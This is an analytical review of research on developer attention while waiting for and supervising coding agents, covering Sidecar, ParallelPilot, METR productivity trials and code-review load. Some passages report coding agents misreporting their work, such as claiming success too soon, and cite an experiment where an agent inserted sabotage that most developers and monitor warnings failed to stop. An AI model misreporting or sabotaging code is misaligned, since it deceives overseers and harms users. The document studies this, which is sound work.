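Software can rarely use the method that found these breakpoints. The method required twenty-five people to watch recordings of short tasks whose steps were nearly the same for everyone, and then a person to recognize those steps live. Nobody can mark the breakpoints in advance for a task like fixing a billing bug. A program could treat a passing test or a saved set of changes as a breakpoint, but a developer often reaches one in her head, such as when she rules out a theory, without doing anything a program could detect.

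### Measuring concentration from logs

A less demanding approach is to estimate whether a developer is concentrating at all. Züger and Fritz (2015) used physiological data to determine when developers were interruptible. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) argued that body sensors can disturb the concentration they measure, so they used the activity logs of Google's engineers instead.

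The researchers first asked 18 engineers to keep a diary of when they were in flow. The engineers tended to say they were in flow when an activity went well, but not when a nearly identical activity frustrated them. No log could record that difference, so the researchers decided to measure focused work, whether or not the engineer felt in flow.

They assume that a focused person does related things. To learn which activities are related, they trained a language model, Word2Vec, on about 12 million working sessions by 59,000 engineers. Word2Vec usually learns which words are related from how often they appear near each other in sentences. Here, activities such as editing code or opening an email replaced the words, and sessions replaced the sentences. The trained model gives a distance between any two activities, from 0 for the most closely related to 1 for the least.

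For a period of work *W*, the measure is the average distance between all pairs of activities *e* and *f*, weighted by how long each lasted:

$$F(W) = \frac{\sum_{e,f \in W} |e|\,|f|\,\text{dist}(e,f)}{\sum_{e,f \in W} |e|\,|f|}$$

The full version adds a few milliseconds to each duration so that instantaneous events count. Suppose an engineer edits code for 40 minutes of an hour and reads documentation for the other 20. If the distance between the two is 0.3, *F* is about 0.13. If she instead splits the hour evenly between code and unrelated email, at a distance of 0.6, *F* is 0.30. The best version of the measure used one-hour periods and counted values below 0.2 as focus, so only the first hour would qualify.

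To test the measure, Brown and colleagues had 51 engineers record every activity for one or two working days and tick a box if they had felt focused or in flow. The researchers scored agreement from −1 to 1. With two possible labels, the score is twice the share of matching labels, minus one.

| Rule for recognizing focus | Median agreement | Equivalent share of matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| Related activities | 0.71 | about 86% |
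| Sessions with unusually many events | 0.40 | 70% |
| Sessions longer than 88 minutes | 0.17 | about 59% |

The measure is clearly better than the two simple rules, but 86 percent may overstate how well it would work on new data, because the researchers tried 480 combinations of settings and reported the one that agreed best with the same diaries. Each simple rule had only one setting. The score also depends on how often engineers ticked the box. If they ticked it for 80 percent of their activities, a program that always output "focused" would score 0.60.

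A survey with 13,383 responses provided a separate check. Engineers with more periods of focus in a quarter said they reached a state of focus or flow more often. This association was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was weak. A hundred more periods was associated with an answer about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for overall activity. Total hours of focus had no significant association with the answers.

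The study did not interrupt anyone, so it provides no evidence that interruptions are more disruptive when the measure indicates focus. A measure based on an hour of activity is too coarse to identify the minute when a developer finishes a step. Software could use it to help decide whether to hold messages for now, but would need something else to determine when to release them.

The logs also did not identify the project an engineer was working on. An engineer who reviewed code for three unrelated projects in an hour would appear highly focused because she did the same kind of task throughout, but a person supervising coding agents could be switching contexts constantly while doing this.

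### A proactive assistant and a persistent one

AI programming assistants make suggestions so often that researchers can study their timing in a short experiment. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that offers suggestions without being asked. It made none while the programmer was typing, waited until she had been idle for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. If her program produced an error when she ran it, the chatbot made suggestions immediately.

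The researchers had 65 students each spend 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 with an ordinary chatbot, in random order. They also randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the proactive assistant. Two were standard versions, one with and one without a button that previewed a suggestion in the student's code. The third, a persistent version, had no such button, waited five seconds instead of 20 and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

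| Version | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot | Increase in tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 18.0 ± 5.8% |
| Standard with preview | 80% | 12.1 ± 5.1% |
| Persistent | 47% | 11.6 ± 5.0% |

Students with the persistent version called it distracting and annoying, and significantly fewer of them preferred it to the chatbot. Yet their programs passed more tests than when they used the chatbot, and the improvement was nearly the same as with the preview version, which most students liked. The 6.4-point difference between the standard and persistent versions is well within the uncertainty of the two estimates. As in the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, the interruptions annoyed people more than they hurt their output.

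Chen and colleagues' experiment was a less clean test of timing than *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) suggests by describing it as a comparison between a "state-aware" assistant and a persistent one. Chen and colleagues do not list the pause while typing among their changes, so the persistent version presumably also responded to what the student was doing. It made suggestions more often, offered more each time, and lacked some of the prompts that guided the standard version. Any of these changes could have annoyed students, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

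The comparison with the chatbot is even less informative about timing, because only the proactive assistants could read the student's code. Some students gave this as the reason for their preference.

### Delaying code suggestions

A second test concerned the short completions that appear in a code editor as a programmer types. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, offered their own assistant to 25 people in a university research environment and analyzed the nine who used it regularly. Over two months, suggestions appeared first after every keystroke, then after a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and finally after a pause that adapted to each developer.

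In the last phase, a language model judged once a minute whether the developer was writing new code or debugging. The pause could range from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and from 1.0 to 1.6 for debugging. Within that range, the assistant set it according to the formula

$$D = D_{\text{base}}\,(1 - K S)$$

where *D*<sub>base</sub> is the middle of the range and *K* is the largest proportional change allowed, about 27 percent for writing. *S* runs from −1 if the developer accepted nothing in the previous minute to 1 if she accepted everything. A developer who rejected most suggestions therefore got them later, though the pause never changed by more than a tenth of a second from one minute to the next.

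The model's labels matched the researchers' for over 84 percent of 100 one-minute intervals. How good this is depends on the mix of labels. If 70 of the intervals were labeled "writing", a program that gave every interval that label would be right 70 percent of the time.

| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
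| Fixed pause | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive pause | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The large improvement came with the fixed pause and is unlikely to be chance. But all nine developers went through the phases in the same order and no group kept the original timing, so the improvement may also have come from developers learning to use the assistant better or moving on to work that suited it. Their initial acceptance rate was also unusually low. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that engineers at Meta accepted 22 percent of suggestions, more than the nine developers did even in the last phase.

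The evidence for the adaptive pause is much weaker. Its advantage over the fixed pause is barely significant (p = 0.045), and the test treats every suggestion as independent although they all came from nine people. In one session with the adaptive pause that Al Awad and colleagues describe, a developer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If the 1,032 suggestions in the table include that session, it supplied a quarter of the suggestions and almost two fifths of the acceptances. Without it, the acceptance rate would be 15.4 percent, the same as with a fixed pause.

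### Why acceptance is not recovery

The acceptance rate can rise without developers accepting more code. Suppose a developer types eight characters and then wants help. If the tool shows suggestions without a pause, she might see eight, type over seven and accept the last, for a rate of 12.5 percent. If it pauses first, she sees one and accepts it, for a rate of 100 percent, but ends up with the same code. In the two-month test, developers accepted the most suggestions in the first phase, which may simply have included more work.

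Seven fewer flickers on the screen may still help a developer, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how easily she recovers her train of thought after a suggestion. She can accept a useful line and then need half a minute to remember what she was about to write, or dismiss a useless one without losing her place. Al Awad and colleagues treat acceptance only as a stand-in for usefulness and note that developers sometimes accept code that they later have to edit.

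Preference has a similar weakness as a measure of disturbance because it also reflects everything else about an assistant. A student might prefer an assistant that interrupts her often if it finds her bugs, and reject a quiet one because she is used to another chatbot. Neither test reports a resumption lag. In both, the suggestion concerned code the programmer was already looking at, so she needed little orientation time.

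The lack of a direct measure matters for software that is supposed to weigh an interruption against its benefit. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose that a coding agent choose among notifying the developer, asking a question, drafting something and staying silent by the rule

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left( \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - C(a) \right)$$

where *U* is the usefulness of an action to the developer and *C* is the cost of interrupting her at that moment. When they searched the public documentation of five deployed coding agents, they found none that described estimating this cost or treating silence as a deliberate choice. The companies may do so without documenting it. But any of them that tried would need *C* in the same unit as *U*, for instance minutes of the developer's time, and an acceptance rate can't be converted into minutes. A company could estimate it by choosing at random which messages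 to deliver at once and which to hold until a breakpoint, and then comparing how long developers take to resume their work and how many mistakes they make.

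## Waiting for a single coding agent

When a developer hands a task to a coding agent, she has to decide what to do until it next needs her. She can watch it, do something small, or return to her own work. The best choice depends largely on how long the agent will run, which she rarely knows in advance. People who use the coding agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its maker, Anthropic, so even short waits can add up.

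### How long an agent works

The closest available measure of run time is the length of a turn, which begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 20 seconds for the same agent. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that publishes their exchanges with agents alongside their code. These developers are early adopters, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the tool maker's own repository.

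The developer in the opening example needed three minutes to recover her place in the billing code. At either median, the agent would finish before then, so she would gain nothing by returning to a demanding task during a typical turn.

In the SWE-chat sessions, nine in ten turns lasted less than a minute and a half, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. At Anthropic, the length reached by the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, while the median hardly changed throughout.

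A few long turns can account for most of the waiting. If nine turns last 20 seconds each and a tenth lasts 20 minutes, the tenth makes up 87 percent of the total. Baumann and colleagues also report averages of 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it. Nine turns in ten are far shorter than that, so either a small number of extremely long turns raise the averages, or the averages include sessions with other agents that the percentiles leave out. Some turns may also include time spent waiting for the user, because a turn in these logs doesn't end when the agent asks a question partway through. An agent that waited an hour for an answer may appear to have worked for an hour.

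### Watching and leaving

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* is a study by researchers from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 12 regular users of AI agents at a large technology company. Four were software engineers, four worked in design and four were researchers. The interviewers asked each person to recount their two or three most recent waits, which people should remember more accurately than what they "usually" do.

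Ten interviewees said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and 11 said they switched to other work, so at least nine did both. Neither option satisfied them. Watching sometimes helped, as when one person stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its reasoning hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it.

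Those who left often stayed away longer than they intended, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Some opened a second chat to plan their next request. The second chat had no information from the run in progress, so they sometimes started another agent just to gather it again.

People would find it easier to choose between waiting and switching tasks if they knew how long the agent would take. One interviewee said it could be five seconds or an hour. The researchers had a language model predict the length of a wait from the request and the agent's first steps, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too long. They suspect that wait times are harder to predict for agents than for compilers because agents explore several approaches and backtrack.

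### A side chat about the same task

The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits next to the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. It has access to the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the code so far, but can't change them. The user can ask it questions or draft her next request there. Sidecar also lists choices the agent has made without instructions, and ideas she may want to explore. In the researchers' example, an agent building a planner for potluck dinners picks its own formula for the number of dishes, and Sidecar lists this choice while the agent is still working.

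Sixteen people tested Sidecar. Eight built small web tools and eight generated short videos. Each worked for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without, on two different tasks, in counterbalanced order. While waiting, participants could do whatever they normally do, as long as they kept the agent's page open. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
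|---|---|---|
| Number of waits | 56 | 63 |
| Median wait | 76 s | 72 s |
| Share of waiting time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the agent was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

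If most waits were close to the median, each person spent four to five of the 15 minutes waiting. The true figure is probably higher, because a few long waits raise the average.

The 35 percent figure understates distraction because it leaves out time in other programs and on phones. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone. The figure is probably too high for coding, however, because it includes people making videos. They left the tab much more often because their agent showed them little more than a spinner, while people building web tools could watch the code accumulate.

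Each person waited only three or four times in each condition, so a few restless participants could have accounted for many of the 26 departures. But the same 16 people left far less often with Sidecar, so who took part probably doesn't explain the difference. It is less clear whether the difference would last, because five participants said that novelty was part of the appeal, and all of them had just watched a tutorial about the tool.

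Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, which was also logged as staying on the tab even though they weren't closely following the agent's work. Sidecar probably kept them on the same subject, so this switch was smaller than one to email or shopping.

The rise in mental demand was among the clearest survey results (p = 0.003). Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it concerned their own problem. But they also spent effort interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and relating them to what the agent was doing, especially when a suggestion was several steps ahead. Mental demand may also have been higher partly because Sidecar took up time when participants would otherwise have rested. The researchers accept that some waits are better left unfilled, since short breaks can help people sustain their attention.

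It is unclear what participants gained from the effort. They felt more involved and considered more alternatives, but they did not rate their performance or their understanding of the agent significantly higher. If staying nearby reduced orientation time, they should have understood the agent better. Still, six people used Sidecar to discover unwanted decisions while they could still stop the agent.

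### Monitoring two things at once

The researchers call this kind of waiting divided monitoring. Someone who leaves a running agent has to keep it in mind while she works on something else, and then remember the other task when she checks on the agent. The researchers argue that this doesn't fit the usual model of interruption, in which attention moves completely from one task to the next.

Six of the 16 participants described something similar. One talked about switching from the main task to a side task, then having to leave the side task to check on the agent, so that "your vigilance is everywhere".

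Waiting for an agent may disrupt a person's other work throughout the wait. Suppose a developer works on her billing code for six minutes while an agent runs, and checks its window once a minute. Each check takes only a few seconds, but in the UNRAVEL experiments, people sometimes lost their place after interruptions of under three seconds. She may work more slowly and make more mistakes even if the agent never asks her anything.

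Most of the evidence for divided monitoring is self-reported. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers did not record activity in other tabs, so they couldn't tell whether the side tasks suffered. The drop in departures is also weak evidence, because people would also stay if Sidecar were more interesting than their email. A more direct test would give everyone the same side task while an agent runs and promise half of them an alert when the agent stops. If those without an alert worked more slowly, monitoring would be the likely reason.

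With a reliable alert, the developer would not need to check whether the agent has finished, but would still wonder whether it has gone wrong. Ten of the 12 interviewees watched the agent because they were concerned it might go wrong.

### When users stop an agent

In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted Claude Code in only 4.5 percent of turns, and it stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent. So apart from requests for permission, when an agent stops, it is usually to report that it has finished.

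Users objected far more often after a turn had ended. About 46 percent of their messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. This figure is approximate because a language model labeled the messages, and it agreed with human experts about whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases. But the gap between 4.5 and 46 percent is too large for labeling errors to explain. Most corrections therefore come when the developer reviews the result, and by then the agent may have built a lot on its mistake.

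Many interruptions come just after Claude Code presents a plan, which it can do before changing any code. Presenting a plan was its last action in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, though this step makes up only 0.1 percent of all its actions. Some of these cases may be closer to rejecting a proposal than to stopping an agent at work. In either case, the user has a short document to judge and no changed files to read, so she should need less time to get oriented than she would after the agent had carried out the plan.

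People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Over a similar range, interruptions rise from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

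That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, and this may not count as an interruption. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which people interrupt more. And people who disliked working this way probably stopped before reaching 750 sessions, so the users who get that far are a selected group.

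Impatience accounts for some interruptions. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 17 percent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 32 percent to people supplying missing technical context or corrections.

Permission requests also interrupt developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic also reports, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Each approved request may take a developer away from other work without changing what the agent does.

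Auto mode lets the agent continue without most of these requests, and Anthropic says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. However, Anthropic sells the product, and a count of refused commands doesn't show how much damage they would have done. Fewer requests give a waiting developer longer stretches for other work, but she has more to catch up on when one does arrive.

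She can't always rely on the agent's summary for this. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an early version of SWE-chat. In 23 percent of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its work, for instance by claiming success too soon. That percentage covers only breakdowns, so the share of all summaries that mislead must be smaller. But until she reads the code, a developer who has been away has little information besides the summary.

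### Whether waiting slows developers down

In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR's report on its follow-up study (2026).

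Completion times alone don't show how much of the extra time was waiting. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. If AI's only effect were to add waits, waiting would take up 19 of the 119 minutes, or 16 percent. The ends of the confidence interval would give 2 and 28 percent. Participants in the Sidecar experiment probably waited for around 30 percent of their time, so 16 percent is possible, but they used much newer agents to build things from scratch. Developers in METR's trial also had to write requests and check the results, and AI presumably saved them some typing, so waiting could have been a large or small part of the slowdown.

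The slowdown may no longer hold. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

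METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports the concern about missing tasks. AI sped up work by 6 percent across the whole sample, but by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the ones they had most reason to hold back.

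Waiting also made the second study harder to interpret, because some developers worked on something unrelated while the agent ran and didn't know how much time to report. Suppose a developer spends two minutes on a request, works on her billing bug for 20 minutes while the agent runs, and then reviews the result for eight. The agent's task took 30 minutes by the clock but only ten minutes of her own time. AI could appear to slow her down or speed her up depending on which figure she reports.

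If the billing bug is also in the study, as a task done without AI, any time she loses on it because of the agent lengthens that task. AI would then look faster partly because the agent had disrupted her other work. METR doesn't say whether this happened.

### Returning to one's own work

None of these studies measured developers' resumption lag in their own work after an agent called for their attention. Participants in the Sidecar experiment had to do only the agent's task, and nobody timed how long they took to return to anything else they chose to start.

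Session logs record only the exchange with the agent. When Baumann and colleagues calculate session length, they exclude any gap of more than two minutes in which the log records no activity by the user or the agent. If an agent finishes at 10:05 and the developer notices at 10:08, reads its changes until 10:14 and then replies, the calculation excludes all nine minutes. The log would look the same if she had spent them making coffee or finding her place in the billing code.

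METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has a similar limit. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimates that they completed the tasks they gave the agent 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR regards this as an upper bound on the real gain. The analysis divides a person's time into ten-minute windows and counts a window in full if the person typed at least one message to the agent in it. If the developer answers the agent at 10:07, the whole window from 10:00 to 10:10 counts as time spent with the agent, whether she needs ten seconds or three minutes to get back to the billing bug. If she loses another five minutes after 10:10, the analysis doesn't count them.

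A researcher could estimate the lag by combining an agent's log with a record of the developer's typing in her editor. The researcher would then compare the time between the developer's last message to the agent and her next manual edit with her usual pauses between edits.

A rough estimate of how long the agent will run would help a developer decide whether to switch to another task while she waits. The median Claude Code session in Tang and colleagues' data contains five messages from the user. If the agent works for 45 seconds after each one, it runs for less than four minutes in total. If the developer switched to her own task each time and needed three minutes to resume it, resuming alone would take 15 minutes. She would do better to stay with the agent, or to give it a task large enough to keep it busy for much longer.

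## Supervising several coding agents at once

While an agent runs, a developer can start a second agent on another task instead of returning to her own work. This fills the wait, but it leaves her with two tasks she isn't following closely, and she has to reorient herself each time she switches between them.

### Three agents at a time

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Half were PhD interns, and the others were engineers, senior researchers and managers. The participants estimated that they spent 45 percent of their coding time with several agents, 49 percent with one and 6 percent without AI.

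Interviewees ran agents in parallel mainly to avoid sitting idle while an agent, a build or a test was running. Supervising the agents can take up all of that idle time. One interviewee who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

Eight of the 14 participants usually ran three agents, and most ran between two and four. The most each person had run at once was generally between three and eight, though one had delegated small, separate issues to 20 agents in the cloud. Nobody measured whether those who usually ran three would have done better with two or four. The researchers recruited people with experience running more than two agents, so anyone who had tried three and gone back to two was less likely to take part.

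All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring agents took effort. One concentrated on a single window and then couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Someone supervising several agents gives them similar instructions within a short time, and the theory of fading goals implies that this similarity will make each instruction harder to recall.

Interviewees also regularly found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and nobody had answered. They missed questions and errors more consistently than any other signal, even though an agent that stops for either makes no progress until someone notices.

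### What the five practices save

Long and colleagues group interviewees' coping strategies into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. The interviews show what people do and why, but not how much time each practice saves.

Planning should reduce interruptions later. Before starting any agents, interviewees divided a large goal into small tasks and often chose one to follow closely. They also told each agent which files mattered, what constraints applied and how to recognize success. An agent with this information should find fewer gaps in its instructions and stop less often. Nine interviewees kept reusable instructions.

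If two agents change the same code, someone has to reconcile their work. One interviewee found that this took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. Isolating agents avoids the problem, and 11 of the 14 interviewees divided the work so that agents wouldn't change each other's output. Some gave each agent its own copy of the project. But the more separate two tasks are, the less information they share, so isolation may reduce repairs but make supervisors take longer to get oriented at each switch.

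Logging shortens orientation time. Seven interviewees kept text files recording the decisions and results of each session, and later gave the files to agents as background. One said they read these files instead of the code. This is quick, but it depends on the files being accurate, and agents sometimes misreport their work.

The last two practices are about finding out which agent needs attention. Ten people arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance, which made each check easier. The other four gave each agent a full screen and had to switch between screens to check on them. With either arrangement, people often missed updates when they briefly turned away.

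Triaging means deciding which agent to attend to next, and it mainly reduces the time agents spend idle. Interviewees looked for completed work, questions, errors and unexpected delays, such as a deployment that should take two or three minutes but is still running after ten.

### Sixteen developers and six tickets

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that supports all five practices and works alongside a developer's usual tools. A language model identifies which planned tasks depend on one another or change the same file, then proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. It also writes the agents' opening instructions. The program records and summarizes each session. A dashboard shows the state of every task, and a task's card blinks when its agent asks a question, reports an error or has been inactive for a long time.

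Sixteen developers from the same company tested the program. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. They worked on two small projects, a dating application and a shopping application, with 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets (short descriptions of required changes). They used ParallelPilot for one project. For the other, they had only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but could still run several sessions and keep notes. The researchers counterbalanced the order and the pairing of tools with projects.

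| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
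| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant, but the others are. Throughput, the number of tickets per minute, rose by 63 percent. The increase in completed tickets might have been larger with more than six tickets to do, since 14 people finished them all with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it.

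Easier switching may account for only part of this gain, because the experiment tested all of ParallelPilot's features together. The tool also planned the work and wrote instructions, so the agents may have had better guidance. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in throughput (a correlation of 0.62), but improvements in monitoring were not significantly associated with throughput. This evidence is weak because the study had only 16 people, who gave their ratings after seeing how much they had finished.

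Some of the benefit may not require the program. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for instance by asking which tasks would change the same file. If this helped them, it also reduced the program's measured effect.

The increase in the number of agents is hard to interpret because ParallelPilot's default plan used three. The average peak of 3.25 may largely reflect that default. It also counts only how many agents were running, so it doesn't measure how well people supervised them.

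The evidence on switching is entirely self-reported. Long and colleagues do not report how often participants switched or how long they took to recover. Someone with an additional agent could have switched more often and still felt less disrupted. Participants also knew when they were using the new program, which their own company had built, and this may have made their ratings more favorable. A person who has been working for 20 minutes has little to forget, and the researchers acknowledge that such short sessions may understate how hard it is to recover context.

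### Keeping track and judging the work

ParallelPilot helped people notice when an agent needed them, but they did not become significantly more confident in their interventions or more successful at redirecting agents. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. But it detected changes of 1 to 2.5 points in many other ratings, so it would probably have detected an improvement of that size in either of these measures too.

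Tracking an agent's status requires much less information than judging its work. A program can tell from a log whether an agent has finished, asked a question or reported an error, without establishing whether the code is right. To judge the code, a developer has to know what the change is supposed to do and check whether it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes visible failures, which make it clear that human judgment is needed, from silent ones, which people find only if they decide to look. A dashboard can draw attention to a visible failure, but if an agent misunderstands its task and encounters no errors, the dashboard will show it as running and later as completed.

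No supervisor can read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second for one coding agent, compared with about five for an adult reader. Three agents writing continuously would therefore produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as a person could read it. The supervisor has to choose what to inspect, and a summary helps only if it includes what went wrong.

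Long and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ye and others in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. Some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts.

Tracking agents by hand is tedious, but it may help people remember the work. Two participants said that checking each session themselves refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. This fits the theory of fading goals, in which each retrieval strengthens a memory. ParallelPilot made many of those checks unnecessary, and some participants felt they knew less about the details as a result. One called this "giving up my internal representation". Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. A dashboard might therefore make monitoring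 easier but increase orientation time when the developer has to step in, though the experiment did not measure this.

The experiment also left out most of the work of judging the agents' output, since participants did not have to review or merge code. The researchers only lightly checked that completed tickets corresponded to real changes. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

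Including review time could greatly reduce the throughput gain from ParallelPilot. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket also needed a five-minute review, during which the developer could do nothing else, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and throughput would rise by about 20 percent instead of 63 percent.

### More output and less review

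In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it enters the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

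The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would probably have occurred without AI, so the researchers (He and colleagues) compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. The true effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting it at only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

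The records do not include how many agents each developer ran, so they can't show whether running agents in parallel increased output. They do show that the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, because the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
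| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, every 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 of those had no human review. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

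Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, even as the work grew. They may also have had less to comment on because automated reviewers had already found the obvious problems. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. But these measures can miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain.

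A developer with several agents can have colleagues judge much of the agents' work. These colleagues probably need more orientation time than she would, because they did not write the instructions or see the agents at work. At this company, pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The reviewers' lack of context could explain the difference, but the AI-written changes may also have been more complex.

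*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads, reports that the pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Vendors' figures generally leave out this cost. Long and colleagues cite a claim by Cursor, which sells coding agents, that parallel agents doubled a customer's weekly pull requests. The figure comes from Cursor's own telemetry and was published to promote its product. A count of pull requests also does not show who reviewed them or how carefully.

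### Mental fatigue

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies about "AI brain fry", its term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. According to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the condition can increase errors and decision overload.

Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue, 14 percent more mental effort and 19 percent more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). People who used up to three AI tools reported gains in productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

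This isn't evidence that a developer should run no more than three agents, because someone can use four tools one at a time or run four agents with a single tool. The survey's results on agents are more relevant. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation*, relaying a CNBC report, says that people with three or more agents were more likely to have mental fog than those with one or two. But not all the respondents were programmers, and an agent that handles invoices may need much less attention than one that changes code.

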